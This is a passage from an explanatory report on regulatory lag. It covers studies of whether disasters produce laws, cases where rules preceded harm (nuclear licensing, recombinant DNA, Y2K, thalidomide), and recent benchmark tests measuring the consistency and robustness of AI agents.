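European regulators have since begun to treat such outages much as the FCC treated telephone failures. From May 2018 an EU directive required cloud services, search engines and online marketplaces to report serious incidents, including those that cost users more than five million hours of service. AOL's 1996 outage would have cost more than 20 times that many hours if every subscriber had counted. Since January 2025 the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms to test their systems, manage their dependence on technology suppliers, and report major incidents within four hours of classifying them as such. The European Commission proposed DORA in September 2020, two years after the British bank TSB locked up to 1.9 million customers out of their accounts while changing computer systems. In October 2025 a race condition,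 the type of fault that killed two Therac-25 patients in Tyler, disrupted Amazon's cloud service for about 15 hours and interrupted banks and many other businesses. A month later EU supervisors placed Amazon, Google, Microsoft and 16 other suppliers under direct oversight, though DORA had scheduled this before the outage. The SEC has regulated the systems of stock exchanges since 2014, after a series of trading failures, but in June 2025 it withdrew a proposal to extend those rules to large brokers.

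### The five dates

| | Availability of internet services | Security and personal data |
|---|---|---|
| First serious harm | By 1999, when customers of online brokers lost money during outages | 1988, the Morris worm |
| First systematic reliability method | 1990, the survey of more than 100,000 computers | 1988, when CERT began to collect reports of flaws |
| First shared standard | None for websites; each company set its own targets | 2004, the payment-card standard |
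| First binding rule | 2018, the EU's duty to report incidents; 2025 for the resilience of financial firms | 1986 against intruders; 2003 for companies that lose data, in California |
| First measured effect | None yet | 2011, an estimated 6 per cent less identity theft from breaches |

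## Studies of whether disasters produce laws

A case history can show that a law followed a disaster, but not how often disasters lead to laws. Some political scientists and economists have instead compared many disasters or thousands of votes.

### Why one disaster can outweigh a steady toll

In 1984 John Kingdon described law-making as three mostly independent processes. The public and officials come to see some conditions as problems. Specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups draft solutions, often years before anyone asks for them. Elections and changes in public mood alter what politicians will support. A law becomes likely when somebody links a problem to a solution at a favourable political moment, which Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster can open a window by making a problem hard to ignore, but if nobody has a proposal ready, attention may move on before anyone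 can write one.

Risks that kill a few people at a time seldom create an opportunity for new laws. Most voters have little reason to study a risk that will probably never hurt them, while the companies that would have to pay for regulation follow the subject closely. A single large accident can change this balance, because news coverage informs voters with almost no effort on their part. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, without killing or injuring any workers or neighbours. Polls cited by the economist Matthew Kahn (2007) in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* found that the share of Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants fell from 57 per cent a month before the accident to 46 per cent a month after it, while opposition rose from 30 to 45 per cent. Smoke from coal-fired power stations harmed people's health throughout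 those years without causing a comparable swing in public opinion.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines focusing events more strictly. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must harm a particular place or community, and the public must learn of it at about the same time as officials do. The last condition matters because it leaves officials and companies no time to settle on an account of the problem before voters hear about it. Road deaths in the 1960s met none of these conditions, although they far outnumbered deaths from any disaster of the period.

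The opportunity to pass laws after a disaster also ends as attention fades. Kahn counted *New York Times* articles and found that coverage of each disaster had fallen to nothing about three years later. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings in 1979–80 and three times in 1987–88. *In the Eye of the Storm* (Arias and Blair, 2024) found that hurricanes raise public support for action on climate change only briefly.

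### Votes after five environmental disasters

Kahn studied whether disasters make members of the US House of Representatives more willing to vote for regulation. Besides Three Mile Island, he looked at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where chemical waste had contaminated the ground; the Bhopal gas leak; the Chernobyl nuclear accident; and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He used 380 votes from 1973 to 2002, taken from the scorecards of the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group that picks each year's most important environmental votes and marks which side it considers pro-environment. Fifteen of the votes dealt with one of the five disasters soon after it happened.

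His equation predicts how likely a member is to take the pro-environment side:

chance = member's usual level + adjustment for the year + B × (1 if the vote followed one of the disasters, otherwise 0)

The equation also allows for changes in the member's general ideology. Suppose a member usually votes with the environmentalists 60 per cent of the time, and all members are 2 points more favourable than usual in 1989. The equation would predict 62 per cent for that member that year. B measures how far votes on the oil spill depart from that prediction.

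B would be positive if disasters made members more supportive of regulation, but Kahn's estimate was −5.4 percentage points. Members were also 2.1 percentage points more likely to miss a vote on a disaster bill, compared with an average absence rate of 9.8 per cent. Kahn suggests that some opponents of regulation preferred not to go on record while voters were watching.

The average hides large differences. Members were 15 points more likely than usual to take the pro-environment side on Love Canal and 27 points less likely to do so on Chernobyl. Kahn lists the result of each vote, and his tallies show how often the environmental side won:

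| Disaster | Votes on the scorecard | Votes the environmental side won | Main federal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love Canal, 1978 | 3 | 3 | Superfund, a 1980 programme to clean up toxic waste sites |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 4 | 1 | Closer supervision, with at least two resident inspectors per plant |
| Bhopal, 1984 | 1 | 1 | A public register of toxic emissions |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 3 | 0 | Little change |
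| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | 4 | 3 | The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 |

The environmental side won eight of the 15 votes, including the 212 to 211 vote on the Bhopal register, even though members were less inclined than usual to support that side.

Kahn's explanation is that disasters change which bills reach a vote. After a disaster, committed environmentalists see a chance to pass a stronger bill, and moderates who would have backed a milder one vote against it. To test this, he compared the sponsors' records. Over their whole careers, sponsors of ordinary environmental bills had taken the pro-environment side 57 per cent of the time, and sponsors of the disaster bills 73 per cent. In the years for which he knew the sponsors, the gap in support between the two kinds of bill was 3.3 points, and it shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.7 once he allowed for the sponsor's record. In UCLA's *Environmental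 Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress*, Kahn says the disasters "polarize the Congress", but stresses that they did not reduce regulation.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between the two groups of sponsors is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A sponsor's record is also only a rough guide to how strict a bill is, especially since most of the 15 votes were on amendments, and four of those amendments were attempts to weaken protection.

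One of Kahn's comparisons fits the explanation badly. In 1975 the House rejected, by 217 votes to 176, a proposal to make the nuclear industry fully liable for accidents. In 1987, after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, it rejected a similar proposal by 300 to 119. Of the roughly 130 members who voted both times, 25 switched from support to opposition and only five switched the other way. The proposals were so similar that greater ambition can hardly explain the change. Other influences could have changed members' views in the 12 years between the votes, and American regulators argued that the design faults behind Chernobyl did not apply to American reactors.

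Kahn's average also rests on only 15 votes. Hundreds of members took part in each, but the average still depends heavily on which votes the League chose. The League normally leaves out votes on which nearly everyone agrees. Kahn's average includes four closely contested amendments to the House's oil-spill bill, but not the vote that passed the bill by 375 to 5 in November 1989. After Three Mile Island, the scorecard also left out a 350-to-10 vote to spend more on training nuclear inspectors. If disasters tend to produce such lopsided majorities, Kahn's sample misses part of their effect.

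Corporate donations may also have influenced the votes. Members who took nothing from corporations were 5.7 points more likely to take the pro-environment side on disaster bills than on other bills. Each extra 10 per cent of campaign funds from corporations lowered this difference by 7.5 points, so it disappeared once corporations supplied about 8 per cent of a member's funds.

### Hurricanes and climate bills

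Every member of Congress heard about the *Exxon Valdez*, so Kahn had no unaffected members to compare with the others. Hurricanes hit some districts and miss others more or less at random, which gives researchers a comparison group. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini (2018) studied 37 hurricanes between 1989 and 2014 in *Hurricanes, Climate Change and Political Accountability*. They counted the bills against climate change that each House member introduced (sponsored) or formally added their name to (cosponsored).

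Members backed 1.3 such bills a year on average. In the year after a hurricane hit their district, they backed about 0.2 more, an increase of nearly 15 per cent. The increase lasted at least four years. It came almost entirely from members with safe seats and was larger among those who already had strong environmental records. But a bill that a member backed after a hurricane was no more likely to become law than any other.

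These results and Kahn's can both be true, because sponsoring a bill is different from voting for one. A member can easily put their name to any number of bills, and most bills never reach a vote. In a vote, members must accept or reject a text that somebody else has written. If disasters inspire bolder bills, the number of members promoting bills can rise while the share of the House that votes for them falls. Gagliarducci and colleagues suggest that Kahn's finding may explain why the extra bills did not produce more laws.

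Unlike a hurricane, an oil spill is also caused by a company, and that company and its industry will lobby against strict bills. A general climate bill affects so many industries that none has to defend itself over a particular hurricane.

A later version of the hurricane study weakens one of its conclusions. In 2018 Gagliarducci and colleagues found no response to tornadoes, snow or other storms, and took this as a sign that hurricanes changed minds about climate change in particular. Their 2025 online appendix, with data to 2020, again shows an increase of about 16 per cent after hurricanes, but also a response of similar size to tornadoes, which people associate less closely with climate change. Members may therefore be reacting to disasters and the attention they bring. The electoral penalty is also less certain. The 2018 version estimated that members lost 1.7 percentage points of the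 vote at the next election for each climate bill they backed after a hurricane. The later estimate is smaller and could be zero, though individual donors did give less.

One study of votes, *Climate-related natural disasters and voting behavior*, does find an increase. It compares US senators' environmental voting scores over 44 years with the losses from natural disasters in their states. Support for environmental laws rose for about two years after an unusual number of deaths, but not after unusual economic losses. The scores cover environmental votes in general, not just bills about the disaster, so overambitious disaster bills would affect them less. Kahn's method would also miss a general rise in support. If a disaster made members more likely to support every environmental bill that year, the equation would attribute the rise to the year, and B would not include it.

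Disasters can also help opponents of regulation by distracting the public. The American Economic Association's *Under the cover of disaster* (2025) describes research by Ethan Kaplan, Jörg Spenkuch and Haishan Yuan, who found that members of Congress vote more often with their special-interest donors immediately after natural disasters, when the public pays less attention to politics.

### Why some disasters change little

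Some types of disaster are more likely than others to have a group ready to use them to press for new laws. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Scientists and engineers had organised to press for earthquake research and stronger buildings, and in 1977 Congress set up a national programme to reduce earthquake damage. Hurricanes were more frequent but had no comparable lobby, so hearings about them focused on relief for the victims. Congress did not create a similar programme for windstorms until 2004.

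Oil spills gave environmental groups pictures of harm that nobody could dispute. The accident at Three Mile Island, by contrast, intensified an old argument about nuclear power without settling it. Opponents pointed to how close the plant had come to catastrophe, while supporters pointed out that nobody had been hurt.

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in several countries, where responses ranged from major reform to cosmetic change. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), a summary of the project, lists conditions that make major reform more likely: governments have already worked on reforms that stalled, the harm is severe and has clear victims and villains, and people feel that the same thing could happen to them. A series of similar disasters also helps, because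 it renews the pressure and gives officials time to refine their ideas. The process often takes a decade or more.

Two oil spills show why the size of a disaster is a poor guide to its effect. In April 2010 the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing about 12 times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*. Balleisen lists the 2010 disaster as a possible case of limited or cosmetic change. The House narrowly passed a bill on offshore drilling that July, but the Senate never voted on it. The Interior Department broke up the agency that had supervised the rig and tightened its drilling rules, then relaxed some of them in 2019. When the *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil in 1989, Congress had been arguing over oil-spill liability since 1975, so its members already knew the options.

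Germany also had a plan to phase out nuclear power before the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. It had passed a phase-out law in 2002, then granted its reactors extra years in 2010. Within months of Fukushima it cancelled the extension, and it closed its last reactors in 2023. France, which got most of its electricity from nuclear power, kept its reactors after the accident.

Romano's *The Crisis Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* examines why the American savings-and-loan crisis affected regulation less than other banking crises did, though more than a thousand savings institutions failed between 1986 and 1995.

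A disaster can even loosen rules. Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock's *Regulatory crisis* describes how the eruption of an Icelandic volcano closed most of Europe's airspace in April 2010. International guidance was for aircraft to avoid ash altogether, which was impossible with ash over so many busy routes. Airlines lost money every day and blamed the regulators' caution, and within a week Britain's aviation authority agreed to allow flights through low concentrations of ash.

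### Harms that never became events

In both the statistical studies and the histories, disasters are most effective at producing laws when a proposal already exists. The Senate had passed a steamboat bill before the *Moselle* exploded, and the campaign for the 1938 drug law was about four years old when the elixir deaths revived it. But the histories give only mixed support to Kahn's view that disasters make laws more ambitious. The elixir deaths led Congress to add a requirement to prove that new drugs were safe, while the steamboat law of 1838 left out nearly all the technical advice Congress had received.

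The car safety law of 1966 seems to contradict Kahn's claim that shocks divide Congress. After the scandal at General Motors, no one in either chamber voted against its bill, and negotiators chose the strongest sections of each version. But the League's scorecards would probably have left out a unanimous vote. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, members fought over the amendments and then passed the final bill almost unanimously. A disaster may therefore divide Congress over the details of a law while making the law itself hard to oppose.

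These voting studies cannot show what Congress would have passed without the disaster. Gagliarducci and colleagues can compare districts that a hurricane hit with districts it missed, but a federal law applies to both. Researchers also cannot compare the Congress that responded to the *Exxon Valdez* spill with one that never heard of it. Historians can look for earlier drafts and hearings, as they have for the 1938 law, and judge how close a bill was to passing. That judgement is uncertain, and the voting studies do not attempt it.

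The choice of disasters also affects the results. Kahn studied five that became national news, so his results cannot show how many others were ignored. He notes that a 1986 chemical spill at Basel, Switzerland, killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine but received little coverage. Some dangers have no recent disaster to draw attention to them. Birkland observes in *Lessons of Disaster* that specialists know about the earthquake risk in places such as Memphis, while the public thinks of earthquakes mainly as a Californian problem.

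Kahn would also have had no disaster to study before the car safety law, which followed decades of ordinary crashes, or before the 1976 medical device law, whose main trigger was a court ruling about a laboratory disc. These researchers start with disasters, so they can test whether a disaster is enough to produce a law, and they have found that it often is not. Testing the other half of regulatory lag, the claim that binding rules come only after serious harm, requires starting with the rules and looking for earlier harm.

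## Cases where rules came before the harm

Some rules seem to have come in time, and each of these cases could be a counterexample to regulatory lag. The US government required licences for nuclear power stations before any company had built one. Biologists restricted genetic engineering before it made anybody ill, companies repaired their computers before the year 2000, and a drug reviewer kept thalidomide off the American market.

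Collingridge's dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is a general reason to expect few such cases. While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

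### Licences for nuclear power stations

Until 1954 the US government had a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. The law that opened it to private companies that year also required them to get licences from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes two stages of licensing. A company first needed a construction permit, which the AEC granted if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe. It then needed a separate licence to load fuel and start up the finished plant. A panel of outside experts reviewed each application.

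The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote its rules early in the history of nuclear power stations, but people already knew that radiation was dangerous. X-rays and radium had injured people since the 1890s, and an American committee recommended a limit on exposure in 1934. The harm done at Hiroshima was also widely known by the time the AEC's own limits took effect in 1957. The AEC based those limits on the committee's later advice.

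The law required the AEC to promote nuclear power as well as to make it safe. In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an experimental reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The expert panel advised that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan and granted a conditional permit, which left the safety questions for later. The reactor, Fermi 1, started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was injured.

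The AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually called WASH-740, estimated the harm that the worst accident at a typical reactor could cause, and judged such an accident extremely unlikely. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, the estimate was up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, but the AEC had not properly calculated how likely the accident was. A 1965 update raised the estimated deaths to 45,000.

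Private insurers would cover no more than $60 million per reactor, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant unless the government provided more. The worst-case damage estimate in WASH-740 led Congress to add $500 million of public insurance in August 1957. The $560 million total was 8 per cent of that estimate, which illustrates Shavell's point that a firm may be unable to pay for all the harm it could do.

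Reactor size then increased faster than companies' experience with reactors. By the late 1960s companies were ordering plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when the largest they had operated produced about 200. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by half while its caseload grew sevenfold, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. In larger reactors, molten fuel might break through the containment, the strong building around the reactor, so safety came to depend on emergency pumps that would flood an overheating core with water. When researchers tested this method in 1970 and 1971 on a model with a core nine inches long, about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways. Although the AEC had required licences early, it had by then approved dozens of large plants without good evidence that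 their emergency cooling would work, as Collingridge's dilemma would predict.

### A chain of failures and Three Mile Island

In 1974 Congress split up the AEC and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, tried to supply the probabilities missing from WASH-740. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed 60 people for three years. They drew event trees, diagrams that begin with one failure and branch each time a safety system works or fails. For example, a reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after shutdown, and in one type of reactor it could melt like this:

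1. The plant loses its outside electricity supply, which happens about 0.2 times a year.
2. The backup pumps that should remove the heat also fail, with a probability of 0.00015.
3. Nobody restores the outside supply within about an hour, with a probability of 0.2.

Multiplying the three gives 0.000006 a year, or about one core melt per 170,000 years of reactor operation. The team then estimated that about half the time, power would return soon enough to run the equipment that traps radioactive material inside the building. If it did not, the building would have about a 60% chance of bursting. A large release by this route would therefore happen about once in 500,000 years of reactor operation.

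This is the product rule, adjusted for failures that are not independent. The backup pumps relied partly on diesel generators when outside power was lost, so they were almost four times as likely to fail then as at other times. If the team had used the pumps' ordinary failure rate, the accident would have looked almost four times rarer.

The team added up all the chains and estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. It thought the most likely melt would kill nobody. Critics objected that the team could have missed some chains, and that the summary made nuclear power look safer than the data justified. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

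On 28 March 1979 a valve at Three Mile Island opened as designed to relieve pressure, then failed to close. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Water drained out of the reactor, and the emergency pumps started automatically. The operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant, and sharply reduced the flow from the pumps. About half the core melted.

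Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Licence applicants had to analyse accidents with a single failure, but not accidents with two independent failures. The relief valve was exempt from the strictest checks because a second valve behind it could stop a leak, and the second valve was exempt because the relief valve was in front of it.

The NRC had warnings before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also interrupted the emergency cooling. An NRC inspector raised the matter for five months without result, and reached two of the agency's commissioners a week before the accident. GAO's *Three Mile Island* reports that the NRC had known about many of the other deficiencies for some time but did not consider most of them important. The NRC also did not act on a finding in its own study, by Rasmussen's team,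 that small leaks were the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in reactors of this type.

The accident is weaker evidence about the estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By early 1979 American plants had run for roughly 450 reactor-years, so the estimate implied about a 2 per cent chance of a melt by then. The team thought its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five, which would put the chance as high as about 10 per cent.

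The early rules did protect the public. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 escaped. Pigford, a member of the President's Commission, argues in a separate opinion, *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, that the accident showed the value of having several barriers, and that the equipment did better than earlier studies had assumed. The containment building's designers had a different accident in mind, but it still worked because it holds in radioactive material whatever caused the leak.

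The NRC responded with new rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans. In December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), since another accident at any plant could ruin them all. INPO sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant, grades it confidentially and reports to the company's chief executive. The industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015) describes how the two systems work together. Plants report dangerous events to the NRC, the NRC warns the other plants, and visiting reviewers check what those plants did about it. Operators at every plant should therefore learn of an event like the one at Davis-Besse in 1977.

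Emergency shutdowns at US nuclear plants fell from several a year per reactor around 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, though nobody can separate the effect of INPO, the industry's own safety body, from that of the NRC, the federal regulator. Both missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin lining to hold in the pressure.

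The drawbacks of the rules are disputed. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues trace five decades of attempts to reform the NRC, up to a 2024 law and an order by President Donald Trump. If caution led companies to burn coal instead, the drawbacks include deaths from smoke.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment. By 1973 researchers could join DNA from different species, making what is called recombinant DNA, with a method simple enough for many laboratories to use.

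In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and those that gave them DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to end the pause and match each experiment's precautions to its estimated danger. The precautions included physical ones, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

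The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory security and banned a few experiments. The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so they bound only scientists whose institutions took NIH money. Companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, did make the guidelines binding on everyone there.

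Of all these cases, the NIH guidelines came earliest relative to any harm, since nobody had fallen ill. They were also the easiest to reverse. After tests suggested that the altered bacteria were much less dangerous than the viruses, the NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it.

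The guidelines placed a modest burden on researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England because the guidelines required the strictest containment. Its rivals at the company Genentech avoided the restriction by building the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover. The rules may not have prevented any harm, but their strict form lasted only a few years, and they may have spared the field a harsher law.

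The guidelines did not address the dangers that later mattered. Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons off the agenda as the Soviet Union was beginning a secret programme to make them with the new techniques. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The NIH then required researchers to hand over their records from similar trials and learned of 691 serious medical events. A rule already required researchers to report such events, but they had reported only 39 on time.

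### The Year 2000 deadline

To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. In 2000, a program that subtracted 65 from 00 would calculate a 35-year-old's age as −65, and might refuse a payment or stop running. Programmers had warned of the problem since the 1970s. Some small failures happened before 2000, and in 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of cash registers that crashed when customers used credit cards expiring in 2000.

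In 1998 the SEC told listed companies to disclose how ready they were for the year 2000 date problem. Congress passed a law that protected companies from lawsuits over honest statements about their readiness, which let firms warn one another about faulty products. Legislators did not order companies in general to repair their software, but bank regulators set deadlines and carried out inspections. The US Commerce Department put the cost to the American economy at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

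Very little went wrong. Some American spy satellites stopped sending usable data for a few days. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were told they had a low risk of having a child with Down's syndrome when doctors should have offered them further tests.

Whether the repairs were necessary is still in dispute. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was wasted, because countries such as Italy and South Korea had spent far less and had few problems, and most firms could have waited to see what broke. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs that American suppliers had already made to products used everywhere. Both arguments have some merit. Waiting was sensible for a payroll program that a firm could correct in a day, but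 not for a bank whose errors would spread to other banks within hours. There is no way to tell how much of the $100 billion went to each kind of system.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1938

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. About 10,000 children were born with damaged limbs and organs, several thousand of them in West Germany. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug in the United States. Under the 1938 Act, passed after the elixir deaths, the company could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

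The FDA gave the thalidomide application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. She thought the evidence of safety was poor and returned the application, which restarted the 60-day review period. She kept doing this for over a year while the company pressed her to approve the drug. In early 1961 she read a doctor's letter in a British journal about nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide, and asked the company to show that it was safe in pregnancy. Doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to birth defects that November, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

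Nobody writing the 1938 Act had thought about birth defects, and Kelsey did not know of them when she first objected to thalidomide. The law worked because it made the company prove its drug safe, so the FDA did not have to know what the danger was. But the law also let companies hand out unapproved drugs for testing, and Richardson-Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who passed it to some 20,000 patients. Seventeen affected children were born in the United States, some to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad.

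Congress closed the gap in 1962 and required companies to show that new drugs worked. Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market each year. If some of the missing drugs would have saved lives, the patients who died without them were much harder to identify than the children Kelsey had protected.

### Judging a disaster that did not happen

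The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) notes that rules against catastrophes are inherently difficult to assess, because catastrophes are rare even without them. A period without a catastrophe therefore doesn't show whether the rules worked, and regulators can claim success even if their rules prevented nothing.

Comparing countries can help show whether early rules prevented harm. Thalidomide is the best example, because the drug harmed thousands of children in countries that allowed its sale. Chernobyl is a weaker comparison for nuclear power. The Soviet reactor had no containment building and spread radioactive material across Europe, but it also differed from American reactors in other ways. The comparison for the Year 2000 computer problem is weaker still, because countries shared software and repairs. There is no comparison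 for recombinant DNA, because other countries with active laboratories soon adopted similar rules.

### The five dates

| | Nuclear power in the United States | Recombinant DNA | Year 2000 problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious harm | 1979, Three Mile Island, in money and not lives | None known from laboratory bacteria; 1999 in gene therapy | 2000, the wrong test results in Sheffield |
| First systematic reliability method | 1975, the *Reactor Safety Study*, for whole plants | Late 1970s, tests of altered bacteria in animals | 1990s, running programs with the clock set forward |
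| First shared standard | 1934, the limit on radiation exposure | 1975, Asilomar | 1997, a British definition of readiness |
| First binding rule | 1954 | 1976 for NIH-funded laboratories; 1977 for everyone in Cambridge | 1998, on disclosure |
| First measured effect | None separate from other improvements | None | None, and economists disagree |

### Conditions for an early rule

In all four cases, an authority already had power over the people it needed to control. The AEC controlled the nuclear fuel, the NIH paid for the research, the SEC and bank regulators supervised their industries, and the FDA reviewed new drugs. The FAA had similar power over aircraft software. No authority had such power over medical devices before 1976 or websites in the 1990s, and rules for them came late.

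Having few people to persuade also helped. Berg could reach most of the relevant biologists with one letter, and Kelsey dealt with one company. The Year 2000 problem involved millions of organisations, but a deadline that nobody could postpone made up for that. Such deadlines are rare because most technologies do not fail on a date known decades ahead.

A vivid worst case seems to help less than one might expect. WASH-740 described one, but regulators spent the next two decades preparing for the wrong kind of accident. Kelsey had no worst case in mind. The protections that worked best, the containment building and the requirement to prove a drug safe, did not depend on anyone predicting the particular failure, though they cost money whether or not a failure was coming.

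Harm elsewhere played a part in most of these cases. The 1938 Act came before thalidomide only because another drug had already killed people. Nuclear regulators could learn from the victims of X-rays, radium and the atomic bombs. Berg's colleagues had only tumours in hamsters to go on, which makes recombinant DNA the clearest counterexample to regulatory lag. However, its rule was a condition of funding, not a law. Nuclear licensing was required by law before any accident at a commercial power station.

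Four successes cannot show that these conditions are enough to produce rules before harm, because nobody has counted the technologies that met them and still went without rules. Another country's example was not enough to bring prompt rules for American steamboats, since Congress was slow to follow France's boiler rules.

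## Tests of capability and reliability in current AI systems

For steamboats and cars, there are records of deaths and distances travelled. For AI, the evidence on reliability lag comes mainly from tests in which researchers give models set tasks and count the failures. Researchers can use these tests to check whether newer models fail less often than older ones on the same tasks, and how the failure rate changes as tasks get longer. The total number of failures also depends on how much people use the systems, so these tests cannot establish whether it is growing.

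### Fifteen models, five attempts at each task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure reliability separately from accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent gets right. They tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

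Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data that the tools returned. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate model, GPT-4o, searched the records for broken rules. From all this they calculated twelve metrics:

| Group | What the metrics compare |
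|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, types of action, order of actions, and cost across repeated attempts |
| Robustness | Accuracy with and without failing tools, reformatted data and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success, measured in three ways |
| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious the violations were |

To score the consistency of results, they took the share of attempts that succeeded, p, and calculated

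consistency = (2p − 1)²

for each task, then averaged over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five has p = 0.8, so it scores 0.6², or 0.36. Three successes out of five give 0.2², or 0.04. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because the formula measures whether an agent behaves the same way each time and ignores whether it is right.

This measure distinguishes between agents with the same accuracy. Suppose two agents each get 60 per cent of their attempts right. One solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time and scores 1. The other has a 60 per cent chance of solving each task on every attempt and scores about 0.23 on average over five attempts. The first agent is easier to use because its owner can find the 40 tasks it cannot do and give them to somebody else.

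Under this formula, a system's consistency score can also stay flat or fall when the system fails much less often. Suppose an old model always solves 40 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 60. Its successor always solves 70 and solves each of the remaining 30 in three attempts out of five. The successor does at least as well on every task and fails 12 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent, but its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.71.

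### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents can behave consistently more easily in customer service, the setting of τ-bench, because it has a narrower range of possible actions than the open web.

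Consistency was the weakest area. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, but smaller models may also score well because they fail the same tasks every time.

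Most models handled failing tools and reformatted data well. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and on the GAIA benchmark it sharply reduced the accuracy of several models. An agent may treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" differently, even though they mean the same thing.

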